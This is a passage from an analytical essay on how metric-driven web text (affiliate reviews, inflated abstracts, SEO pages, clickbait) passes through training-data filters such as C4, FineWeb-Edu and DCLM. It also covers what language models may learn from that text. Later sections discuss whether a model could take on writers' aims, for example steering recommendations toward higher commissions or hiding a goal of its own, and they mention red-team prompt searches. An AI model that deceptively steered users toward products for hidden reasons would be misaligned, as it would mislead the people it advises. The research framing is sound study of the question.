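Between the first row and the last, the measured score rises by a third and quality falls by about a tenth.

However, the table assumes that she would work for ten hours whether or not the essay was graded. If she would spend only four hours on an ungraded essay, two on each activity, its quality would be 2.83. The essay in the last row is still better than that, although she spends an hour less checking her argument. A grade can therefore lead her to write an essay that is better overall but less reliable about facts.

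Writing for grades may also teach skills that make the unmeasured work easier, which is the case where C₁₂ is negative. For example, a student who learns to state her argument clearly may find its gaps sooner. According to The Hechinger Report, research has consistently found that high school grades predict university performance better than admissions tests do. A teacher who sees a student's work for a year has more evidence of the student's ability than a grader has after three minutes of reading.

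### More praise in scientific abstracts

Universities and funders can easily count a researcher's papers and citations, but finding out whether her results are right may take years. So she has a reason to make each paper look important, especially in the abstract, the summary at the top.

Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched a large database of biomedical papers for 25 positive words, including "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". At least one of these words appeared in the title or abstract of 2.0 percent of records from 1974 to 1980 and 17.5 percent of those from 2014. Neutral words showed no such increase.

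Part of this rise comes from the method of counting. The linguist Mark Liberman noted on the blog Language Log that more of the later records included abstracts, and that abstracts had become longer, which gives any word more chances to appear. Per million words, he counted 292 uses of the 25 words in the early years and 1,152 in 2014, about 3.9 times as many. He also noted that "bright" usually described light and "supportive" often described a type of medical care. But even the smaller increase he found is far larger than the 46 percent that Vinkers and colleagues found for the same words in books between 1975 and 2009.

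Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024) later found a similar trend in orthopaedic surgery. In *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, they counted how often 139 promotional adjectives appeared in 112,916 abstracts. The average rose from 1.1 per abstract in 1985 to 2.6 in 2020.

Vinkers and colleagues suspect that researchers exaggerate to get published, but they didn't test this, and they acknowledge that science may have improved. Positive words were less common in 20 highly cited journals than in the whole database. This is a little surprising if praising their own work helps researchers get into competitive journals, though Vinkers and colleagues suggest that stricter reviewers there may remove such words.

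Grant applications provide a better test, because researchers can compare successful ones with failures. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, each additional percentage point of promotional words went with about 46 percent higher odds of success, after allowing for the applicant's record, age and gender and the type of grant. An application with an 11 percent chance would then have a chance of about 15 percent. Proposals with more promotional words were also estimated to be more innovative and to attract more citations, so some of the praise may have been deserved.

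### Results just past the threshold

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. In many tests, this requires an estimate at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much estimates vary by chance. This threshold is a convention, so results should be about as common just below it as just above it. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals and found signs of too many results just above the threshold.

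Published results can pile up just past the significance threshold because journals reject those that miss it, which is selection. Authors may also adapt by trying different analyses until one passes, which is known as p-hacking. If there is no real effect and an author tries five independent analyses, the chance that at least one will pass a 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Brodeur and colleagues found that the problem was less severe in randomised trials and worst in studies using instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside influence on a cause to estimate the cause's effect. This may be because instrumental variables leave the researcher more choices.

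Publishing only statistically significant results can distort the literature even if every author is honest. Suppose a drug's true effect is to lower blood pressure by 2 points, and many teams run small trials, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. A trial reaches significance at the usual 5 percent level only if its estimate is at least 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.94 points, which happens about 27 percent of the time. If journals publish only those trials, every published estimate will be at least 47 percent too high.

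Authors can also change how they describe results that miss the threshold. In *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends*, Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022) found that "approaches statistical significance" had become less common, while "a numerical trend" and "nominally significant" had become more common. The newer phrases still suggest an effect that the trial hasn't established.

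### Paper mills

Some researchers who need a publication buy one from a paper mill, a business that sells finished manuscripts or places in the list of authors. Paper mills often use templates and invented or reused data. Their customers may want only an entry on their record, like a student in the model who places no value on checking and spends all ten hours on what the grader measures.

Richardson and colleagues estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025) that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific articles was doubling about every 15 years. Better detection may account for some of the apparent growth. In 2026, Scancar and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that a program trained on retracted paper-mill articles had flagged about a tenth of 2.6 million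 cancer papers. A flag means only that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of known fakes, and honest authors sometimes use the same formulaic wording.

### What peer review can catch

Journals ask other researchers to review most papers before publication, and reviewers often reject bad work or make authors correct it. Reviewers may be part of the reason positive words rose less in high-impact journals. But Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that revision after review reduced the pile-up at the threshold, or that economics' five most prestigious journals had less of it. Reviewers see the analysis the authors chose to submit, and usually can't tell how many others the authors tried.

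Even a careful reviewer may let an inflated claim through along with a true finding. Suppose a large trial of a blood pressure drug correctly reports a fall of 2 points, with a margin of error of half a point. The abstract then calls the drug "a promising new way to prevent strokes", although the trial didn't count strokes. The reviewer can check the 2 points against the data, but "promising" has no agreed definition, and she may not think the word is worth arguing over. Such wording can still affect readers. *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication* cites studies in which the wording of abstracts changed how people interpreted the findings. A developer who drops the paper from a training set to avoid the claim about strokes also loses an accurate measurement.

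## How much metric-shaped text survives into training sets

No developer can read a training set of several trillion words, so programs select the text in steps, each of which keeps some kinds of page more often than others. Researchers have measured how some of these steps change the share of broad page types, such as product pages and news articles. None of the audits described here counted pages written to a metric, so any figure for those must be inferred from the shares of these broader types.

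### Which pages the crawler saves

Common Crawl can't visit every page, and it gives more of its visits to domains with high harmonic centrality. For a domain x, this score is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other domains y, and d is the fewest links it takes to get from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, and a domain two links away adds ½. Search engines also use links, so a firm that gathers links to raise a review site's search ranking will usually raise the site's crawl priority too.

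Affiliate reviews on established sites will probably get into training sets, as will most freely available news stories and scientific abstracts. Popular posts get in only if the crawler can read them without logging in, which excludes much of Instagram but not open forums or blog comments.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a training set made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and found that its largest sources overlapped little with the most visited websites. Google's patent site was the largest source, and the top 25 also included Wikipedia, newspapers and several publishers of open-access research.

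Site owners can also turn crawlers away, usually with a robots.txt file that lists which ones should stay out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) documented rapid growth in restrictions on AI crawlers in 2023 and 2024. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to block these crawlers. An affiliate site earns nothing unless people find it, so it has a reason to let them in if it hopes chatbots will recommend its pages.

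If owners act on these incentives, blocking will raise the share of text that people wrote to be found. But an affiliate site can allow search crawlers and still block those that collect training data, and older snapshots contain newspapers that have since blocked crawlers. Testing the prediction would require comparing the robots.txt files of affiliate sites and other sites over several years, which the audits described here didn't do.

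After the crawl, a program reduces each page to plain text, discarding menus and page code, including the addresses behind the links. An affiliate review therefore loses the code that earns its owner a commission, which Bevendorff and colleagues used to count such pages. A sentence such as "we may earn a commission" may remain, but without one, neither a text-only filter nor the model can identify the page as an affiliate review.

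### Rules that remove pages

C4's filters deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and every page with fewer than five sentences. The punctuation rule removed many headlines, whether or not they were clickbait. It would delete "She Didn't Believe It When She Saw It" but keep the article below it, and it would also keep a headline that ended in a question mark.

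C4's makers also dropped any page with a word from a list of obscene terms. A furious post would pass this filter if it contained none of those words. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Together the rules cut the snapshot's English text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion.

Newer pipelines use different rules. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from Essential AI, started with 248.4 billion documents from 101 snapshots. Removing duplicates left 70.5 billion, keeping only English left 34.8 billion, and rules about text quality left 23.6 billion, under a tenth of the original.

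These rules reject pages with fewer than 50 words, so a single short post fails, but a long discussion or a typical abstract is long enough. Most pages can contain up to ten words from a list of obscene terms, and lines don't have to end in punctuation, so the headline and the angry post are both more likely to survive than they were in C4.

One rule rejects pages where a single two-word phrase takes up more than 20 percent of the characters. In a 1,500-word review of about 9,000 characters, the 12-character phrase "best blender" would have to appear about 150 times, or once every ten words, to reach that limit. A writer who knew the BM25 formula would stop long before that, so the rule removes crude keyword stuffing but not competent SEO.

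Rules based on particular words can also go out of date. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) compared the vocabulary of Chinese snapshots from different years. The words typical of gambling and pornography changed quickly, possibly because the operators of banned sites return with new wording.

### Copies and near copies

If 200 websites republish the same article, removing duplicates can leave just one copy. This undoes some of the effect of selection, since copying no longer gives popular text extra weight. But it has much less effect on adaptation, because authors who imitate a successful page usually use their own words.

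Programs usually compare two pages by their Jaccard overlap J, which is the number of short word sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Suppose two headphone reviews each have 1,000 sequences and share 500 of them. Together they have 1,500, so J is 0.33. They would have to share about 824 to reach 0.7, the target in *Essential-Web v1.0*. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so the program uses a shortcut that notices a pair with probability

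P = 1 − (1 − J⁹)¹⁴

| Overlap (J) | Chance that the program notices the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 87% |
| 0.9 | more than 99% |

Two reviews that share half their phrasing will therefore almost always both survive.

Essential AI also looked for near copies only within each snapshot, and removed only exact copies across snapshots. Review sites often change the year in a title and a few lines of text to make an old page look current. Such a page could enter the dataset once from every snapshot that contains a new version, while an unedited abstract would enter once from each address.

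### Filters that compare pages with good writing

After applying the rules, many developers score the remaining pages for quality. An older method uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A small model trained on Wikipedia has low perplexity on text that resembles Wikipedia, and the developer discards pages with high perplexity.

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) divided 5.8 million pages from late 2020 into three equal groups by perplexity. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.11 percent of the highest-perplexity group and 0.42 percent of the lowest. One hate speech detector flagged similar shares of the two groups, 5.66 percent of the highest and 5.77 percent of the lowest, though another flagged modestly more in the highest. Luccioni and Viviano didn't look for clickbait or SEO text, but their results suggest that a perplexity filter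 can miss objectionable content written in an ordinary style.

It can miss advertising for the same reason. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, found that a filter trained only on scientific papers and textbooks let through an advertisement for online roulette, and they note that advertisers usually write politely. They added a second model, which they trained on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam and other messages, and combined the two:

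score = 0.7 · z(good) − 0.3 · z(bad)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the page's perplexity exceeds the average for that model, and a lower score is better. A polite advertisement might have a z of −0.5 under the first model, which would make it look better than average. If its z under the spam model is −1.5, its combined score is −0.35 + 0.45 = 0.10, slightly worse than average.

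Kim and colleagues kept the best 30 percent of pages under each method and checked how many pages with a high educational score were among them. The second model raised this share from 71 to 82 percent. Popular and unpopular tweets would probably both do badly under their method, because the filter learned from the style of tweets and had no information about likes.

Bahri and colleagues found a way to detect bad writing without examples of it. They applied a program that OpenAI had built to recognise text from GPT-2, an early language model, to 500 million pages from Common Crawl. In a small test, its scores correlated fairly well (0.74) with people's ratings of language quality. The pages with the worst scores included the essay-selling sites and pages containing strings of search keywords, but Bahri and colleagues give no overall share for either. The keyword pages scored badly because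 they were incoherent, so this method would probably miss a fluent affiliate review.

### Shares before and after two quality classifiers

Two public datasets from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, use quality classifiers. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a small model to reproduce the ratings. Li and colleagues trained DCLM's classifier to recognise text similar to examples of good writing they had chosen. Most of these examples were conversations with GPT-4, and others came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

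In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how each classifier changes the mix of page types. They cleaned a sample of Common Crawl with rules and removed duplicates, which reduced it from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. They labelled each page with one of 24 formats, then selected the 30 billion tokens that each classifier scored highest. The table gives each format's share of the text.

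| Type of page | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu classifier | After DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
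| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Each classifier kept 15 percent of the text overall, so a format's survival rate is 15 percent times its share of the text after filtering divided by its share before. By this calculation, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 54 percent of academic writing, 28 percent of tutorials, 14 percent of listicles, 5 percent of product pages and 3 percent of spam.

A published abstract is therefore the most likely of the texts discussed so far to survive filtering. The classifier responds to scholarly language, which an abstract has whether or not its author exaggerated. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes a stricter recipe for medical text, which keeps formats such as academic writing, excludes listicles, news and user reviews, and requires a label of high technical correctness. But a small language model assigns that label from the text alone, so it can't check whether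 a trial of a blood pressure drug supports a claim about strokes.

Content-farm articles probably also do well, since a how-to article from eHow would count as a tutorial. Both classifiers increased the share of tutorials, although some of the increase may have come from careful teaching material.

Whether an affiliate review survives filtering depends on its format. A list of the "10 best headphones" could count as a listicle, which survives at about the average rate. If the same recommendations looked more like a sales page or keyword stuffing, they would fall into a format that both classifiers cut. Reviews with many affiliate links tend to be lists, so many of the most commercial ones may be in the format more likely to survive.

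How often popular posts survive depends heavily on the classifier. FineWeb-Edu's keeps 8 percent of text from comment sections, while DCLM's keeps 22 percent. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that, in a pipeline modelled on a recent public one, 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary reader comments passed all the filters after text extraction.

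FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps 11 percent of news articles, and DCLM's keeps 6 or 7 percent. These are averages for all news, and Wettig and colleagues didn't compare articles with and without clickbait headlines. A headline might barely change the score when a classifier rates the whole page.

The classifiers remove much of the openly commercial text, but the kinds of writing that people produce for clicks, likes and citations keep their total share. Product pages, listicles, spam and user reviews together fall from 18.7 percent of the text to 7.6 or 8.5 percent. News, comments and academic writing together make up 20.0 percent before filtering and 20.8 or 21.2 percent afterwards.

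These sums include much writing that no metric distorted, and they leave out blogs and tutorials that people wrote to rank in search results. The labels are also imperfect. Wettig and colleagues' large model was at least 75 percent confident in only 79 percent of its format labels, and their small classifier agreed with it on 92 percent of those. The table covers only the text left after the rules had removed seven-eighths of it, so it can't show how much spam the earlier steps caught.

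### Labels for advertising and persuasion

A format label usually describes how a page looks or reads, which is only a rough guide to why somebody wrote it. In *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026), a collection of labelled pages, the labels reflect a page's layout, "not the commercial intent of the page", so a page that exists to sell products counts as a list if it shows them in a grid.

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses categories closer to purpose, called registers, which are varieties of text that belong to particular situations. One of them, informational persuasion, covers advertisements and commercial sites. In a large English dataset, about 421 billion tokens had this label. The nine main registers add up to about 2,850 billion tokens, so informational persuasion would be roughly 15 percent of the total. The figure is imprecise because a page can have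 several labels or none.

Myntti and colleagues used the dataset before its final cleaning, since cleaning might have affected some registers more than others. Their 15 percent therefore has no matching figure for the cleaned text. It also cannot serve as an estimate of metric-shaped text, because the category is too broad. A plumber's page listing services and prices counts as informational persuasion even if the plumber has never thought about search rankings.

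They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each register and tested it on standard benchmarks. The models trained on informational persuasion and on news did poorly. The model trained on the opinion register, which includes reviews and opinion blogs, ranked fourth. A developer guided by these results would remove advertisements but keep reviews, and might also keep reviews that were written to earn a commission but read like sincere opinions.

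### Scores that developers add

The people who build training sets also rely on metrics. In 2019 OpenAI made WebText, the training set for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. Readers can vote after seeing only the headline, so a page could qualify because of a tempting headline. But the threshold was low enough that a link a few people liked on a small forum got in as easily as a viral story.

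DCLM's classifier has a less direct connection to votes. Some of its examples came from Explain Like I'm Five, where people vote on answers and writers can learn what wins. Most came from conversations with GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. A web page scores well if its wording resembles these examples, so the classifier may pass on some of the style that earned votes and ratings. None of the audits described here measured how much.

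FineWeb-Edu's educational score is a stand-in too, since it reflects a language model's rating of a page rather than what anyone learns from it. Kim and colleagues used high educational scores as the correct answers when they tested their own filter. If some kinds of useful page get scores that are too low, a filter that also rates them too low will still do well on that test.

Developers usually defend a classifier by training models on the pages it selects and testing them on benchmarks. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments with models of about 1.4 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 51.6 percent with the cleaned crawl, 54.2 percent with FineWeb-Edu's selection and 55.1 percent with DCLM's. But the models trained on these selections were worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity was 12.1 with the cleaned crawl, 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's selection and 14.0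 with DCLM's.

Wettig and colleagues also tried to find out what the classifiers were selecting. They matched each selection's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each combination. This recovered 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 35 percent of DCLM's. Much of FineWeb-Edu's gain therefore comes from the kinds of page its classifier selects, while DCLM's depends more on which pages its classifier selects within each kind.

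The best training data also depends on the benchmark. In the last step, weighting, developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each benchmark. For MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, the predicted mixture increased academic writing from 2.7 to 16.8 percent. For HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the sensible ending to a passage, it reduced academic writing to 1.9 percent and increased tutorials from 3.6 to 20.2 percent.

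Such predictions can be unstable, as the results for listicles show. The method cut their share when the target was either benchmark alone, but nearly doubled it, to 5.7 percent, when the target was both. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are sensitive to noise. A developer who followed the prediction for both benchmarks would train the model on more "Top 10" pages, possibly only because of noise in the experiment.

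Weighting can also add text from outside the crawl, such as the academic PDFs in Olmo 3's mix. An abstract that the web filters removed could still enter the training set as part of a PDF of the full paper, but an affiliate review that they removed usually has no other source.

### A rough range for affiliate pages

Affiliate pages made up 2.35 percent of Bevendorff and colleagues' crawl. Starting from that share, they would make up about 2.1 percent of what remains after FineWeb-Edu's classifier if they survived it as well as listicles do, and about 0.5 percent if they survived only as well as spam. The same calculation for DCLM gives about 2.4 percent if they fare like listicles and 0.6 percent if they fare like product pages.

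The calculation uses a share of pages in place of a share of text, and it depends on one crawl resembling another. The earlier filters may also have raised or lowered the starting figure. Still, even half a percent of the web text in Olmo 3's mix would be more than 20 billion tokens, which is plenty for a model to learn what such reviews look like.

Estimating similar ranges for clickbait, posts written for likes and exaggerated abstracts would require a starting figure, which the audits don't provide. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels every page by type, so researchers could sample each type and have readers look for signs of each metric's influence. Even after a careful count of a public dataset, the amount of such text used to train the most widely used models would remain uncertain, because companies rarely disclose the training data of the models they release.

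## What a model can learn from text written to a metric

Counting affiliate pages can't show whether a model that learns how such reviews read also picks up their opinions of the products, or even comes to pursue commissions itself. The argument that models take up their writers' pursuit of a metric has five premises:

1. Web text reflects its writers' pursuit of metrics.
2. A model has to represent that pursuit to predict the text well.
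3. A model can act on what it represents.
4. The pursuit then appears in the model's output even when nobody asks for it.
5. Post-training leaves it in place.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument by training models on popular tweets and on documents about reward-seeking. Other experiments and some simple arithmetic are also relevant. The conclusions differ for wording, beliefs and aims.

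### Wording, beliefs and aims

Suppose many affiliate sites recommend blender A, which is mediocre, because its maker pays high commissions. A model trained on their pages might learn the wording of lists headed "our top picks", the false claim that A is the best blender, or the aim of recommending whichever blender pays the most. It could also learn that affiliate writers recommend whatever pays and use this only to predict what they will write, which is easy to confuse with having the aim itself.

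As with the recipe site, an experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by changing the reward. She could tell the model that blender B now pays a higher commission. Then she could ask it to continue an affiliate page and, separately, to advise a customer who wants a good blender.

| What the model learned | Continuing an affiliate page | Advising a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | A list of top picks, with no preference for A or B | The same |
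| A false belief that A is best | Recommends A | Recommends A |
| Knowledge of affiliate writers' aim | Recommends B | Recommends the blender it rates highest |
| The aim itself | Recommends B | Recommends B |

### How prediction passes on a skew

Prediction alone is enough to pass on a skewed opinion. Suppose one blender page in five is an affiliate page, and that affiliate pages recommend A 80 percent of the time and other pages 20 percent. If nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two kinds of page, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of

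0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Without the affiliate pages it would be 20 percent.

Now suppose the text starts with the heading "best blender", which affiliate pages use six times as often as other pages. Three in five pages with that heading are affiliate pages, so the probability of A rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The heading raises the probability only by making it more likely that the text comes from an affiliate writer, without giving the model any information about blenders.

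In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an analysis of how people might use such models safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make this point in general terms. A prompt that presents the model with a page headed "best blender" can't make the page name the best blender. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. Presenting the title this way made such a claim more likely, whether or not the model could support it.

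The output also depends on decoding, the method of turning the model's probabilities into text. A program can pick each token at random according to the probabilities, always take the most likely one, or do something in between by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows how often the program would recommend A if B were the only alternative.

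| Text so far | Random picks (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heading | 32% | 18% | 0% |
| "Best blender" | 56% | 62% | 100% |

Decoding can either exaggerate a skew or remove it. If a model always gives its most likely answer, a probability of 56 percent becomes 100 percent, and one of 32 percent becomes zero.

With more blenders to choose from, the skew can decide the answer even without the heading. Suppose there are five blenders, the other pages divide their recommendations evenly among them, and affiliate pages give A 80 percent and its four rivals 5 percent each. A then has a probability of 32 percent and each rival has 17 percent, so a program that always takes the most likely answer will always recommend A. It would do so even if only one page in a hundred were an affiliate page, because A would have 20.6 percent and each rival just under 20 percent.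 Independent reviewers rarely split so evenly, but the closer they come to an even split, the less affiliate text it takes to decide the answer.

### What good prediction requires

The claim that web text reflects its writers' pursuit of metrics is well supported for only some writers, such as the students in the ranking contest. eHow's freelancers mostly wanted to finish quickly, and selecting texts by a metric can change a collection even if no writer pursued that metric. A crawler usually saves the winning headline without its click rate or the headlines it beat, so training data contains the results of pursuing a metric much more often than a record of the process.

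A model predicts better if it can tell what kind of writer it is reading. When A and B are the only blenders, its average loss on the blender's name is 0.50 if it can distinguish affiliate pages from others and 0.63 if it can't. Training therefore favours models that learn this difference.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes infer a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions from the text. He illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. Of the articles the model generated, 31 percent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent only with the third.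 A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98 percent of the time from the model's internal state after five tokens.

Real reviews give a similar result. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the model's 4,096 internal units came to track whether the reviewer's attitude was positive or negative. It predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92 percent accuracy, although the model had never seen the ratings. But an honest fan of blender A and a writer who wants a commission both express a positive attitude, so this unit couldn't distinguish them.

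A third example concerns whether models can represent a writer's goal, such as being truthful. Lin and colleagues collected questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38 percent truthfully. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Andreas takes this as evidence that models can represent a writer's wish to be truthful. But the prompts also included sample answers, so the model may have copied their style without representing anyone's goal.

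None of these experiments tested whether a model needs to represent the pursuit of a metric. A model can predict most blender pages from the pattern that affiliate sites favour A. The reason they favour it helps only when something changes, such as the commission on B, and few reviews mention what their writers earn. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a very capable model can't predict people without modelling their surroundings, because what people write depends heavily on their circumstances. They add that the model will probably represent distant causes in less detail, which may include a retailer's commission rates. The premise is therefore more plausible for a capable model that was also trained on guides to affiliate marketing than for the small models in these experiments.

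### Predicting a writer and acting like one

A model's representation of writers affects what it writes. When Andreas set his model's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 percent of the articles it generated fitted that type. Radford and colleagues made their model write positive or negative reviews by fixing the value of the one unit. In both cases, though, an experimenter chose what the model should express.

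A model can predict a fraudster's next email without having the goal of defrauding anyone. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a model that predicts the text people produce and one that pursues a goal of its own, and they think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a model that hides such a goal. Once a model knows a lot about the world, they argue, the additional goal of predicting the next token is very simple to represent, so other goals would not be much simpler. Their argument is theoretical, and they expect that settling some of the questions will require looking inside models.

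A fake review that perfectly imitates an affiliate writer misleads its reader as much as one written by someone who wanted the commission. The difference between imitating the writer and having the writer's goal matters more when the same model advises a customer. A model that just predicts affiliate writers would write like one there only if something in the conversation suggested it.

A model that predicts skilled people may also get worse results than they do. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe two reasons in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. One is that the people may have had information that isn't in the text. In their example, an expert buys a stock when she can tell it will rise and sells when she can tell it will fall, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained only on the trades will buy or sell at random and predict a profit either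 way.

Product reviews create the same problem. If reviewers who write "after a week of testing" usually have sound opinions, a model can learn to follow those words with a confident verdict. It then does so even when it writes the words itself and nobody has tested the product.

A model can also wrongly treat its own output as evidence about who is writing. Suppose it randomly picks blender A under the heading "best blender". Six in seven training pages with that heading and recommendation were affiliate pages. If affiliate sites recommend a sponsor's toaster at the same rates as A, the chance that the model will recommend that toaster further down the page rises from 56 to 71 percent, and the rest of the page becomes more like an affiliate review.

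The other reason that Douglas and colleagues give concerns plans with several steps. They imagine a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winning games start with a heart, so a model asked to produce a winning game will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds to the end. Overall, the model wins two-thirds of its games, compared with three-eighths for the random players.

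A model that predicts people who chase clicks may similarly avoid strategies that most of them fail to finish. A model that can describe or imitate the pursuit of a metric is therefore not necessarily good at pursuing it.

### When nobody asks for it

Small models reproduce unwanted text without being asked to. For *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of general text and had it write 4,096 short texts without a prompt. A program that detects offensive language rated their average toxicity at 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. One would expect this from a model that reproduces the mixture in its training data, so the premise holds for wording.

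There is also evidence that models learn skewed beliefs. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, models given an ordinary prompt tended to repeat popular mistakes, and large models did so more often than small ones. The researchers had picked questions on which common opinion was wrong, so the result doesn't show how often models are wrong in general. Andreas adds that a model trained on writers who disagree takes on the beliefs of whichever writer it is predicting, rather than having a single set of beliefs. On this view, a skewed belief is an answer the model tends to give when the prompt contains little information about who is speaking. In the blender example, that answer is A, which the model would give 32 percent of the time.

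These experiments give no such evidence for aims. A model that recommends A to someone who asked for honest advice may simply be repeating a common opinion. The experiments would show that it was pursuing commissions only if its advice changed when the commission did.

### Whether imitation goes further than the writers did

A model might also pursue a metric further than the people who wrote its training text did. David Krueger raised the worry that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so a model trained on people's behaviour might learn the simpler rule. Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that people don't act optimally, and that a good predictor of people will learn the difference. Their reply is part of an argument that AI systems trained to imitate people are unlikely to cause human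 extinction.

In the blender example, affiliate pages recommend A 80 percent of the time. A model that predicts 80 percent has an average loss of 0.50 on those pages. A model that mistakenly predicts 99 percent, because it treats selling A as the pages' goal, has an average loss of 0.93, and training would push it back toward 80 percent. The 80 percent rate may reflect years of trial and error by the sites' owners, but a model that imitates the pages only reproduces the result and doesn't add to it.

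This applies only to the model's predictions. Decoding can still turn 56 percent in the predictions into 100 percent in the output. A publisher can also generate a thousand reviews and keep the ones that rank best, which continues the trial and error with a model instead of the freelancers.

### Critics and other writers

The web also includes complaints about clickbait and plenty of writing by people who weren't writing to a metric. In the example, the four in five pages without affiliate links bring the probability of A down from 80 to 32 percent. They reduce the skew but don't remove it, and they reduce it less under headings that affiliate sites favour.

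Complaints have a smaller direct effect. If complaints that never recommended A replaced some of the ordinary pages, and there were half as many complaints as affiliate pages, the probability would fall from 32 to 30 percent. Complaints probably do more to teach the model about affiliate sites. A model that has read many complaints can warn a shopper who asks about "best blender" lists, but it can also write a more convincing list for someone who wants one.

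### Labels that separate sources

If a model can tell good sources from bad ones, it can learn from both and imitate only the good ones. Developers can help by labelling the text. Korbak and colleagues tried this with a method called conditional training. A program scored every training sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put one marker before sentences with acceptable scores and another before the rest. The model learned to predict all the sentences, including the toxic ones. When the researchers later used the model to generate text, they prompted it with the marker for acceptable sentences.

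The average toxicity of its output was 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the ordinary model's. The researchers also tried the method on personal information and on untidy code. They measured general ability by how similar a model was to GPT-3. Removing the worst documents also reduced unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it made the model much less similar to GPT-3. Conditional training reduced the similarity less.

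However, the same program labelled the training text and graded the output, so the result could leave out anything the program tends to miss. The models trained on labelled text also remained open to attack. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds. A program would find it hard to recognise affiliate reviews once their links are gone, so a developer who wanted to label them would find it easier to count the links and attach a label before extracting the text.

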